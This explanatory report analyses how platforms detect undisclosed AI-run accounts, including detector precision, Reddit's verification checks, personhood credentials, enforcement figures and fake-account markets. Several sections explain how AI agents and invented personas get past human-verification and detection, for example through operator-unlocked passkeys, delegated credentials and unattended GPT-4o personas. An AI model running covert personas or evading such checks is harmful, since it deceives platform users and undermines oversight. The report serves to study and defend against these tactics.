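A detector that seldom makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, if the accounts it is looking for are rare. Three quantities determine how often this happens. Prevalence, p, is the share of all accounts that are of the kind sought. The detection rate, t, is the share of those accounts that the detector flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of genuine human accounts that it wrongly flags. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are of the kind sought, is then:

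precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The top of the fraction counts correct flags, and the bottom counts all flags.

Suppose 1% of a platform's 100 million accounts are undisclosed AI accounts, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 900,000 of the million AI accounts, but it also flags 990,000 of the 99 million people. Its precision is about 48%, so a platform that suspended every flagged account would suspend more people than AI accounts.

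If only 0.1% of accounts are AI, the detector finds 90,000 of them but still flags almost a million people, and precision drops to about 8%. To raise precision to 90%, the platform would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01%, or one mistake per 10,000 people.

| Prevalence | False positive rate | AI accounts flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900,000 | 990,000 | About 48% |
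| 0.1% | 1% | 90,000 | 999,000 | About 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 90,000 | 9,990 | About 90% |

Even in the last case, nearly 10,000 people would have to prove themselves or appeal.

Platforms can get closer to that rate by checking flagged accounts a second time. Suppose that, at a prevalence of 0.1%, the platform runs a second test with the same error rates on all 1,089,000 flagged accounts. If the two tests make independent mistakes, 81,000 AI accounts and 9,990 people remain flagged, and precision rises from 8% to 89%. However, the platform now misses 19% of the AI accounts instead of 10%.

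Making the two tests independent is the hard part. If both are based on the text, the engineer will probably fail both. Checking logins or links to other accounts would be a better second test for her, but Dana would pass it too.

Nobody knows how many accounts are automated, which makes these methods harder to apply. Hays and colleagues recall that when Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company estimated that bots made up less than 5% of the users it earned money from, while Musk believed the share was much higher. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts behaved like bots. These figures cover bots in general, including declared ones like the river-level account, but they leave out Dana.

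Yang and Menczer used OpenAI's classifier to score 1,140 fox8 bots and 1,140 humans, and chose the threshold that best separated the two groups, which gave an F1 of 0.84. At the same threshold, the classifier labeled 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts (41%) as bots, although the researchers believed that such bots were still rare. When they examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen".

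### What the scores of academic detectors mean

Published detectors often have accuracies above 95%. Hays and colleagues investigated whether this reflected good detectors or easy tests by trying very simple rules on the standard Twitter datasets, which other researchers had used to train complex models. On one of the most widely used datasets, a single yes/no question was enough to classify 98% of accounts correctly.

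The human accounts in one bot-detection dataset came from a project on natural disasters, and all of them had tweeted the word "earthquake". A detector trained on this data can score well by checking for that word, without learning anything general about bots. When Hays and colleagues trained models on every dataset but one and tested them on the remaining one, the models did poorly.

The human labels in most of these datasets are doubtful too. Hays and colleagues found no robust evidence that people can recognise bots by eye, and they cite Gallwitz and Kreil, who identified individual accounts mislabelled as bots in popular datasets. A detector trained on such labels may repeat the errors without lowering its score, because the test data is labelled the same way.

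Newer detectors may have similar weaknesses. *TRACE-Bot* combines profile details, activity patterns and the scores of two AI-text detectors, and it correctly classified 98.5% of accounts in the fox8 data and 97.5% in the simulated data. But when Wang and colleagues tested each part alone, the profile details did as well as the full system on the fox8 accounts and better on the simulated ones, at 99%. The human profiles in the fox8 data come from collections that researchers had made years earlier, so the detector may have learned to tell the collections apart as well as to tell bots from humans.

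The fox8 dataset contains as many bots as humans, unlike any platform. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 98% on it. Their published scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged 4 of the 228 humans in the test, a false positive rate of about 1.8%. With the same error rates on a platform where 0.1% of accounts are bots, precision would be about 5%. A test with 228 humans is also too small to show whether a detector has reached the 0.01% false positive rate that a large platform might need, because a detector that good would wrongly flag only about one person in 10,000.

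Asking a language model whether an account is automated is not a reliable way to detect bots. *MAG-Bot* (2026), which proposes a system of several AI agents for this task, first tested a single model on 100 accounts, and it classified 56 correctly. The published scores imply that 73 of the accounts were bots, so labeling every account a bot would have been more accurate. They also imply that the model mislabeled 13 of the 27 humans as bots. Reddit's system has much more information than a prompt and a few recent tweets, so this result is weak evidence of how well that system performs. But it does show that using a language model is not enough to make a detector trustworthy.

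### What only the platform can see

Academic detectors work from an account's public profile, posts and followers. The platform also has private login and device records, and it can study accounts that it blocked before they posted anything. If the accounts of forty apparent neighbours share one office network, the platform can see this directly, while a researcher has to guess it from what they write and whom they follow.

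Platforms can also check their own guesses, while outsiders have no comparable source of correct answers. After a platform challenges a suspicious account, it learns whether the account passed, and appeals reveal some of its mistakes. It can review a random sample of flagged accounts to estimate its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are actually automated, without knowing how common automated accounts are overall.

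Researchers' access to public data has also been shrinking. Twitter suspended their free access in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that this might make it impossible to repeat their study or find new botnets. Three years later, both *TRACE-Bot* and the study by Trokhymovych and colleagues still used the fox8 accounts as their example of real AI-driven bots.

Platforms keep their detection systems secret, and they have a reason to, since bot operators would study any published details. But secrecy also makes flattering figures hard to check, and Hays and colleagues point out that platforms may have an incentive to misrepresent how common bots are. To check Reddit's figures, an outsider would need a sample of what the system flagged and what it let through, with the evidence for each decision.

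## Asking suspected bots to prove there is a person

When a detector flags an account, the platform can ask whoever runs it to prove that a person is there, instead of suspending the account or ignoring the flag. In the earlier example, where one account in a thousand was an undisclosed AI account, the detector flagged 90,000 AI accounts and 999,000 people. Suppose the platform challenges all of them, 95% of the people pass, and 80% of the AI accounts fail. It would then restrict 72,000 AI accounts and about 50,000 people. AI accounts would make up 59% of the restricted accounts, compared with 8% of the flagged ones.

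This kind of challenge also doesn't depend on writing style. Every text classifier may flag the engineer who drafts with a chatbot, but she can still pass by touching a fingerprint sensor. The 80% figure is the weak point in the example, because an AI account fails the challenge only if its operator can't or won't complete it.

### Reddit's check, step by step

Reddit announced human verification on 25 March 2026, in the same post as its bot labels. It starts the process when an account shows signs of automation. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) gives posting speed as an example. PPC Land suggests that Reddit may also challenge AI agents that browse the site without registering as apps. Huffman said the checks would be rare and most users would never see one.

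Some of the people asked to prove they are human will have done nothing wrong. Graham and Carlon (2026) point out in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot* that people also post repetitively by hand, and that Reddit users have made a participatory culture of it.

Reddit then asks the user to confirm that a person is behind the account. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, users could at first do this only on their own devices, with Face ID or a passkey, a login method that replaces the password. Reddit was also considering World ID, a service that scans people's faces and eyes, and planned to use government ID only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia. By November, Novaknown listed World ID among the methods in use, but it cited coverage from March, so it is unclear whether Reddit has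 introduced it.

If nobody passes the check, Reddit may restrict the account. If somebody does, Reddit has what it wanted, even if AI writes every post.

It is hard to tell how well the checks have worked since March. Reddit's most quoted figure, 100,000 accounts removed per day, comes from an older removal operation, according to a correction by PPC Land. To judge the checks, an outsider would need to know how many accounts Reddit challenged, how many passed, and how many that passed later turned out to be automated.

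In October, Huffman also announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience". McKay (2026), in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*, reports that Huffman justified the change as necessary for personalization, while Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) gives curbing scraping and automated traffic as a key reason. A login requirement may slow scrapers, but it proves very little about who is posting, because new Reddit accounts were on sale for about nine cents each, according to Novaknown.

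In December, Reddit began introducing a model that predicts users' ages. Adults whom it mistakes for teenagers will have to verify themselves through outside companies, according to *Reddit Expands Restrictions for Kids and Teens* (Yildirim, 2026). This check is separate from the one for suspected bots, but an adult could have to prove both that they are human and that they are over 18.

### Presence, uniqueness and legal identity

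The methods Reddit named prove different things.

A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The user's device keeps one secret and gives the other to the website. To check the user, the website sends a random number, and the device asks for a face, a fingerprint or a PIN before signing the number with its secret key. The website verifies the signature with the other key and never receives the face scan or the fingerprint.

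Huffman likes passkeys because "a human has to touch, or do or look at something", as 9to5Mac quotes him. In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026), he called Face ID and Touch ID the "most lightweight" option and said they prove someone is there, or get "pretty far" toward proving it. Developers test websites with software that imitates a passkey device, so a program might pass unless Reddit checks what kind of device produced the signature. Even a genuine device shows only that someone unlocked it at that moment, and the same person could do this for forty accounts.

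World ID is meant to prevent a person from enrolling more than once. A device called the Orb photographs the person's face and irises, and the system turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of people who have already enrolled. The person then keeps a credential on their phone and can use it without giving a name. A website that accepts World ID could therefore limit how many accounts each person has. But the credential doesn't prove that the person using the phone is the one who enrolled.

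Government ID can establish a legal identity. Reddit wants an outside company to examine the document, so that Reddit never learns the user's name and the company never learns the username. Huffman still ranked this method last for security and privacy. ID checks are also vulnerable to AI. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driver's license, and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports.

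| Method | What a pass shows | Can one person verify forty accounts? | C: Dana | D: unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, with face or fingerprint | Someone was probably present at that moment | Yes | Passes | Passes if its operator responds |
| World ID | The credential came from someone who enrolled once | Only if the website sets no limit | Passes | Passes if its operator uses a credential |
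| Government ID | Someone presented a legal identity | Only if nobody counts repeat uses | Passes | Passes if its operator shows an ID |

### Why Dana passes every check

None of the methods tests whether a nurse called Dana exists, so the marketing employee behind her account can pass them all. If Reddit challenges the account, the employee can pass by looking at a phone. World ID is no harder, because the employee is a unique person and can enrol as one. If the law requires government ID, the employee shows their own passport, and the outside company confirms to Reddit that the check succeeded.

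Reddit could catch more invented personas if it compared the document with the profile, but a passport doesn't list its holder's occupation, and Reddit users rarely post under their legal names. Reddit has also promised not to collect such information. That promise protects Dana's operator as much as people who need a pseudonym.

Before Reddit introduced the checks, the University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 comments under AI personas in about four months. Novaknown argues that these accounts would have passed, since each had a researcher behind it. That is probably right if the check tests only whether a person is present. A strict limit on accounts per person might have forced the team to use fewer personas or recruit more people.

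The football fan in account D is more likely to fail the check, because nobody is watching when the challenge arrives. But if the operator sees the message in time, they can unlock a phone and hand the account back to the agent. At one minute per account, a person could verify IntelEye's 1,000 working accounts in about 17 hours. Checking that a person is present therefore makes a large operation more work to run but doesn't rule it out, and repeated checks would add to that work.

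### X's one-dollar fee

In October 2023, X began a trial called "Not a Bot" in New Zealand and the Philippines. New users there had to confirm a phone number and pay $1 a year before they could post, reply or like. Those who didn't pay could only read. X said it wanted to reduce spam and bots, not make a profit.

A fee of a dollar a year is trivial for one person, but it adds up to $10,000 a year for an operator with ten thousand accounts. Novaknown reports that in October 2026 a phone number that would pass X's sign-up check cost 31 cents, so adding a dollar would more than quadruple that expense. Paying the fee doesn't prove that a person is behind the account, though, and Dana's operator would pay only one dollar.

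Adler and colleagues object that fees burden people with low incomes most and do too little to deter the most profitable abuse. A $1 fee won't stop a scammer who expects to earn $500 from an account, but it may exclude a teenager in Manila who has no bank card. In April 2024, Musk called a small fee for new users the only way to curb bots. The trial did not lead to a worldwide fee that year, and it remained unclear whether the fee had reduced bots in the two countries.

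### Digg and the problem of counting votes

Digg, a site where users vote on links, shows what can happen when a platform can't tell how many people are taking part. Its new owners, including its founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian, opened a public test version in January 2026 and closed it two months later (PC Gamer, 2026). Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that chief executive Justin Mezzell said an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts had undermined voting. According to Chowdhry's *Digg*, the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, without success.

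Bots clearly harmed Digg, but by the company's own account they were not the only cause of its shutdown, and it might have failed without them. Digg also said on X that it had not found "the right product-market fit", the Daily Dot reports. In its closing statement, quoted in disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (2026), the company admitted that it had underestimated how loyal people were to existing platforms. A young site with few real users is also easier to flood, since a thousand fake votes can decide its front page.

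Passkeys alone probably wouldn't have saved the voting system, because somebody with forty accounts can unlock a phone forty times. To count votes fairly, a platform needs evidence that each vote comes from a different person. Reddit has the same problem on a larger scale. Novaknown found a seller offering upvotes for two cents each, cast from accounts at least six months old and delivered gradually so that the rise looked natural.

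### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Microsoft, the University of Oxford and other institutions, propose a personhood credential, a digital credential meant to show that its holder is a real person without revealing anything else about them. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody should be able to link a person's activity on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

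A person first enrols with an issuer, such as a tax authority that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who hasn't already received one, using evidence with an offline component, such as an appearance in person or a physical document. Adler and colleagues rely on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. The issuer should keep as little information as possible.

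When a forum later asks for proof, the user's device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum learns that the user holds a valid credential and hasn't used up the forum's limit. It also receives a pseudonym that stays the same on this forum but differs on every other site. The forum can recognise a second sign-up with the same credential, but it can't use the pseudonym to trace what the person does on other sites.

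Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. A single issuer could exclude people or misuse their data, and they would have no other issuer to turn to. If people could collect unlimited credentials, the limit would not work. With k issuers and a website that allows m accounts per credential, one person can verify at most k × m accounts there.

Suppose a hospital forum accepts credentials from three issuers and allows one account per credential, so each person can verify three accounts. Dana's operator would need at least 14 people to verify her forty invented neighbours. If the forum allowed three accounts per credential, so that people could keep work and private life apart, five people would be enough. Each choice that gives honest users more freedom also reduces the number of people needed to verify the neighbours. Dana alone needs one credential,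 which the employee already has.

Credentials would also make penalties last. If the football fan's operator had to sign up with a credential, the platform could refuse that credential in future without learning who held it. This would come close to penalising the operator instead of the account. But it would also shut out anyone the platform had banned by mistake, and Adler and colleagues warn that lasting penalties could hurt users who broke a rule by accident. A working appeal process would therefore matter even more.

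### Lending, sale and delegation

A credential proves that a person enrolled, but that person may not be the one using it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a website lets people verify unlimited accounts. Workers would verify one account after another and hand each to an AI system, much as people now solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each. Limiting the number of accounts per credential discourages this, because anyone who lends out a credential gives up some of their own accounts. But that loss doesn't matter to someone who never planned to use the website.

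Others may sell their credentials outright or have them stolen. To limit the damage, Adler and colleagues propose that credentials expire or that holders periodically confirm they are still the rightful owners, for example by showing that they still have the passport they enrolled with. If lost credentials are easy to replace, people can sell one and ask for another, but making replacement hard could leave someone who loses a phone without access to important services.

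Adler and colleagues mention that issuers may themselves create fraudulent credentials for their own purposes. A government that runs influence campaigns would have an obvious motive to do this. A platform could refuse that government's credentials, but that would also shut out the country's honest citizens unless they had another issuer.

Delegation to AI agents is the hardest of these problems because it can happen without any fraud against the issuer. A person can verify an account, then let an agent run it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an AI system to deceive other users. They respond that one profile does less harm than hundreds. That is a good answer when the harm depends on the number of accounts, as with rigged votes or fake crowds, but a weaker one for the person talking to the agent.

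They also acknowledge that a platform would struggle to notice a handover after sign-up. It would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours, which an agent like D can avoid.

Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent that openly identifies itself could also present a credential to show that a real person is behind it. The platform could then suspend that person's right to send agents if the agent misbehaved. This helps operators who want to be honest, but it does not make the football fan's operator disclose anything.

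### Privacy, anonymity and exclusion

Many Reddit users distrust even limited checks. CyberInsider reports that some said they would leave if verification threatened their anonymity. Huffman has promised that no verification system will reveal users' real identities to Reddit, or their usernames and activity to anyone else, but users have to take most of this on trust. Adler and colleagues say it is an open question how people without expertise in cryptography could confirm that such promises hold. They also warn that a dishonest website could use a fake credential check to trick people into uploading their ID.

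A dissident who suspects that the state can trace a credential may stop posting, even if the cryptography is sound. Hostile governments could also withhold credentials from their critics, whose posts would then look less credible than those of verified supporters. In the United States, the Constitution also protects anonymous speech.

World ID raises its own concerns. Some governments restricted its data collection, alleging that it broke local law, though some later lifted the restrictions. Its associated cryptocurrency gives both the issuer and users a financial interest in enrolment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led World ID's development. Adler and several coauthors worked at OpenAI, although they wrote that their paper does not endorse World ID or any other system.

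Many people couldn't get a credential that requires official ID. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official ID and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. But a credential that doesn't depend on government documents could give some of these people access to services that now exclude them.

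Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional, for extra features instead of basic access. This might not last, because they also argue that once trustworthy operators of AI agents can prove themselves, others will treat unverified agents as suspicious. The same could happen to people. If most members of a hospital forum carry a badge, readers may dismiss a nurse who refuses one for fear of her employer.

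Whether the gain justifies the inconvenience depends on what the platform wants to protect. Limits per person would make it much harder to fake a vote or a crowd of neighbours, and a site like Digg might accept a lot of inconvenience for that. They would do little to help someone decide whether to believe a single nurse. Reddit keeps the burden low by challenging only accounts that look automated, so most users don't have to prove anything. Dana's operator probably won't have to either, because a person types her password and publishes her posts.

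## How well enforcement works in practice

Platforms report removing huge numbers of fake accounts, but these figures count only the accounts they caught. Better evidence comes from researchers who opened or bought fake accounts and then checked how many survived.

### The companies' own counts

The largest figures are for Facebook, where Meta took action against about 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and estimated that fake accounts made up 5% of daily users. These numbers come from Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation.

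| Quarter | Fake accounts Meta acted against on Facebook | Estimated share of Facebook users |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |
| July–September 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| April–June 2025 | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| January–March 2025 | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| October–December 2024 | 1.4 billion | 3% of monthly users |

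The annual totals vary just as much. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* gives 6.5 billion removals for 2019, 2.62 billion for 2023 and 4.33 billion for 2024. VAB, a trade body for video advertising, took the numbers from Meta's own data, though its members compete with Meta for advertisers.

Reddit's best-known figure, about 100,000 account removals a day, predates its human verification checks. Facebook removed nearly a hundred times as many accounts per day in 2025, but that doesn't mean it enforces its rules better.

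X mostly announces individual sweeps. Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, describes an October 2026 sweep, shortly before the US midterm elections, of accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia. In August, X said it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. In July, it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts that were posting automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). X posted live updates on that campaign for 24 hours. Montti (2026), in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, describes the updates as a look at how the spam evolves and how X counters it.

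LinkedIn counts actions instead of accounts. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said in July 2026 that it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day and had stopped billions of other automated actions in about two months (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). Social Media Today found in LinkedIn's EU disclosures that the inauthentic activity LinkedIn detected rose 46% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

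TikTok publishes the number of accounts it removes and detailed reports on covert influence operations. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) judged TikTok's reporting the most transparent of seven platforms. But TikTok removed the smallest share of fake accounts in their test of enforcement.

### What a removal count leaves out

Facebook could remove 2.7 times as many fake accounts in 2019 as it had monthly users because removal counts include every replacement account a spammer opens and loses. A spammer who lost an account every ten minutes and immediately opened another would add 144 removals a day, despite never having more than one account at a time. The count also leaves out accounts that go undetected, such as one that poses as a nurse for a year.

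Removal counts are also a poor measure of how many fake accounts remain. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, Facebook's quarterly removals fell by half, while Meta's estimate of the share of accounts that were fake rose from 3% to 4%. Both then rose. LinkedIn's 46% increase and Reddit's higher spam detections may partly reflect better tools.

Meta's prevalence estimate is more useful because it covers the accounts still on Facebook. But in mid-2025 Meta switched from reporting a share of monthly users to a share of daily users, so the table doesn't show a clean trend. Accounts that rarely log in, such as the dormant ones Meta found in Pakistan, would barely affect a share of daily users.

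The estimate also depends on recognising fake accounts. Meta estimates other kinds of violation by labelling samples, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in its figure for nudity on Instagram to changes in reviewer training and workflows. If Meta estimates fake accounts in a similar way, it counts a persona that fools the reviewer as a real person.

Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that its automated systems had found 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted against in late 2025 before any user reported them. This figure excludes fake accounts that neither Meta nor its users noticed, so it doesn't measure the share of all fake accounts that Meta catches. If Meta finds 999 accounts and a user reports one more, the rate is 99.9% whether ten or ten thousand other fake accounts remain.

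Enforcement mistakes are also hard to judge. Meta reported that in late 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 instead gives an "enforcement precision" of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which suggests that 8–9% of enforcement actions were wrong. The first error rate is much lower because it divides mistakes by all content posted, and Meta took no action on most of that content. For fake accounts, Meta publishes the number of removals, the prevalence and the share it found before users did, but not precision.

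### "Fake" does not mean "run by AI"

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines fake accounts to include personal profiles for businesses, organisations and pets. A profile for a family's dog therefore counts toward the same total as an account run by a foreign influence operation. The river-level bot would count if it had a personal profile. The engineer who drafts with AI would not count, however much of her writing the chatbot does. Dana, the football fan and a scammer who types every message by hand count only if Meta catches them.

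Even counts for a narrower category can be hard to interpret. Meta said it took down 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in 2025. PPC Land cites an earlier Meta figure of nearly 12 million for the first half of that year alone. The earlier figure included WhatsApp, which may explain the difference. Neither figure separates accounts run by people from those run by software.

X's figure of 42,000 chatbots comes closest to a count of undisclosed AI accounts, but it covers only one campaign against automated replies and probably would not have included an account like Dana's.

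AI-written text may be an especially poor sign of a fake account on LinkedIn. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, flagged 40% of long posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated, but many of these probably came from real members promoting themselves. Srinivasan accepts that people refine their thoughts with AI, and the new "Seems like AI slop" button lets readers complain about a post without accusing its author of being a bot.

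### The Notre Dame test of 2024

Radivojevic and colleagues tested whether eight platforms would detect an AI-driven bot that used manually created accounts and an ordinary web browser. They checked its posts from 10 June to 31 July 2024 for removals or warnings.

The researchers eventually got an undetected bot account onto all eight platforms. X took no action, although the bot used the website in a way that X's rules forbid. Mastodon's moderators also did nothing, although the researchers had neither declared the bot nor disclosed its use of AI. TikTok required several CAPTCHAs but missed an unlabeled video of the Cliffs of Moher. LinkedIn let the bot in on the first attempt.

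Facebook and Instagram did better, each suspending three accounts before a fourth stayed active. The suspended Instagram accounts also lost access to Threads. Threads asked for a phone number on the fourth attempt, but the bot ran without further interruption once a person supplied one. The researchers suspected that Meta had reacted to repeated logins during testing, and perhaps to the empty profiles. An operator who logged in less often and added a photo might therefore have needed fewer attempts.

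The experiment was a very mild test of enforcement. Almost every post contained just the word "test", which no classifier could recognise as AI-written. For ethical reasons, the bots didn't reply to, like or share anything, so other users had no reason to report them. On Reddit, the bot posted in a private community that the researchers had created, and it broke no rule. Because each account made only one post, the experiment showed that a script could get in but didn't measure how long a more active bot would last, such as one that argued about an election every evening.

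### NATO's purchases of fake engagement

A larger and newer test comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which has bought fake engagement since 2019 to see how platforms respond. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published 126 posts from 28 accounts of their own, avoiding political topics, and then paid commercial sellers for followers, likes, comments, shares and views.

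The sellers delivered this engagement through 30,011 accounts. Because the researchers knew these accounts were fake, they could measure the share that each platform removed, which no transparency report allows.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2024 | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 99% | 70% |
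| X | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | Not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | Nearly 100% | 68% or 83% |

The study gives both figures for TikTok, one in its table and one in its text.

On average, the platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. The average for the six platforms other than VKontakte, a Russian network, was 43%. Radivojevic and colleagues cite an older study in which Twitter had suspended only 153 of 849 bots in a year-old dataset. X's result is much better, but the bots in the two studies may have been very different.

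Deleting a fake account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of the fake engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half the accounts but none of the engagement. Readers who judged a post by its likes would still think it was popular.

User reports led to few additional removals. After five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts. No platform removed more than a quarter of those reported, and X removed only 2.5%. Automated systems had presumably already caught the obvious cases, so the remaining accounts may have been harder to judge. TikTok, the only platform that discussed the findings with the researchers, removed the fake activity from the posts it was shown but left similar activity on the other posts.

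The researchers also tried to open accounts automatically. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. TikTok and YouTube allowed automated registration without a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram usually required one, but an outside service could solve it. Although Facebook was among the strictest platforms at registration, it left 61% of the sellers' accounts online.

One part of the study tested a setup that resembled account D. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote posts for an invented persona, another service made images of the character, and a scheduling tool published the results. Once set up, the system ran without human intervention on every platform in the study. The persona was simpler than the football fan because it published posts but didn't hold conversations. About two months after the experiment began, Bluesky removed all the researchers' accounts there and X removed two of four. Both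 platforms cited inauthentic behaviour, but the two accounts X removed had taken part in fake follower activity, so their removal doesn't show that X recognised AI-written posts.

The researchers also bought ready-made advertising accounts and paid the platforms €130 to promote posts from fake accounts. These ads received 206,234 views. When the researchers then ordered fake comments on the ads, TikTok let none through and Facebook almost none, while Instagram showed more than three times as many as they had ordered.

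The accounts in this study existed to inflate numbers, so its removal rates probably overstate how often platforms remove accounts like Dana's or the football fan's, which have to persuade people. In an analysis included in the study, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, found that newer fake accounts interact less with each other and more with real people, leaving short, relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers. Cyabra judged 22% of 3,622 profiles in a discussion of Russian drones over Poland to be inauthentic. Nobody knew in advance which of those profiles were fake, whereas the purchased accounts were known to be fake.

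Enforcement of labeling rules seems to have similar gaps. Indicator, an outlet that investigates online deception, audited hundreds of synthetic images and videos and reported in October 2025 that platforms frequently failed to label them. Its March 2026 audit of five social platforms again found multiple gaps. Both audits covered individual images and videos, not accounts.

### Who finds covert networks

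Covert influence networks make up a tiny part of the removal totals. Meta told the UK committee about six networks from its March 2026 threat report. Together, the networks had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 Pages and 704 Instagram accounts, and Facebook removes that many fake accounts in well under a minute.

Platforms have to look beyond suspicious sign-ups to find these networks, because the operators try to make each persona convincing. One Iranian network used invented political scientists to create posts and a second set of accounts to amplify them. Meta says it removed this network before the network had built a real audience. A Pakistani network used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and produce realistic videos.

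X also credits its own safety team with finding the bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). The campaign that made the news involved only about 200 of those accounts, or 0.1%, which had posted in ways that could manipulate the US debate over AI and energy.

AI developers can see a different part of an operation because they have the operators' prompts and drafts. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the claims spread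 far enough that officials had to deny them.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention. A platform that looked only for suspicious accounts could have removed the comments and missed the articles, which were the more successful part of the campaign. OpenAI can close a ChatGPT account but can't remove a Facebook profile. AI companies and social media platforms need each other's information. For example, a lead from OpenAI helped Meta find the "International Burke Institute".

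Outsiders have found networks too. Journalists exposed IntelEye's agents, and researchers found the fox8 botnet because its operator was careless. These discoveries don't show how many networks remain hidden. A careful operator who uses a private model may leave little for outsiders or AI developers to find.

Some operators also come back after their accounts are removed. In its report for the second half of 2026, Meta says it removed about 9,000 accounts and other assets belonging to a terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself on Meta's platforms. Whether a removal keeps an operator away depends largely on how easily the operator can start again.

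### The price of a new account

Most platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to their phone. This has created a market in which sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive the codes for people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in Science, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

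According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of a verification in the year to July 2025 was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn. Prices were much higher for WhatsApp ($1.02) and Telegram (89 cents).

Those prices cover phone verification, not a finished account. The researchers found that verifying a fake American Facebook account worked only 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another, mainly because platforms can often recognise and block virtual phone numbers, while a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. At 26 cents per attempt, the US average across platforms, a 21% success rate brings the cost of each success to about $1.24, assuming the seller doesn't refund failures.

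Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues averaged the prices of finished accounts across three markets. An Instagram account cost less than one euro cent and an X account 1.3 cents, compared with about 9 cents for Facebook and 72 cents for VKontakte. Some of these prices are lower than Cambridge's figure for phone verification alone, so the accounts on sale probably vary greatly in quality.

### When a ban deters

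Whether bans deter an operator depends on how long an account lasts and what it earns in that time. Suppose an account costs c to set up and earns v a day after running costs, and the platform has the same chance q of removing it each day. The account will last 1/q days on average and earn v/q. Replacing it is worthwhile as long as v/q is more than c, so bans make the business unprofitable only if:

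q > v/c

An account that costs 50 cents and earns 5 cents a day pays for itself in ten days. To deter its operator, the platform would therefore need more than a 10% chance of removing the account on any given day.

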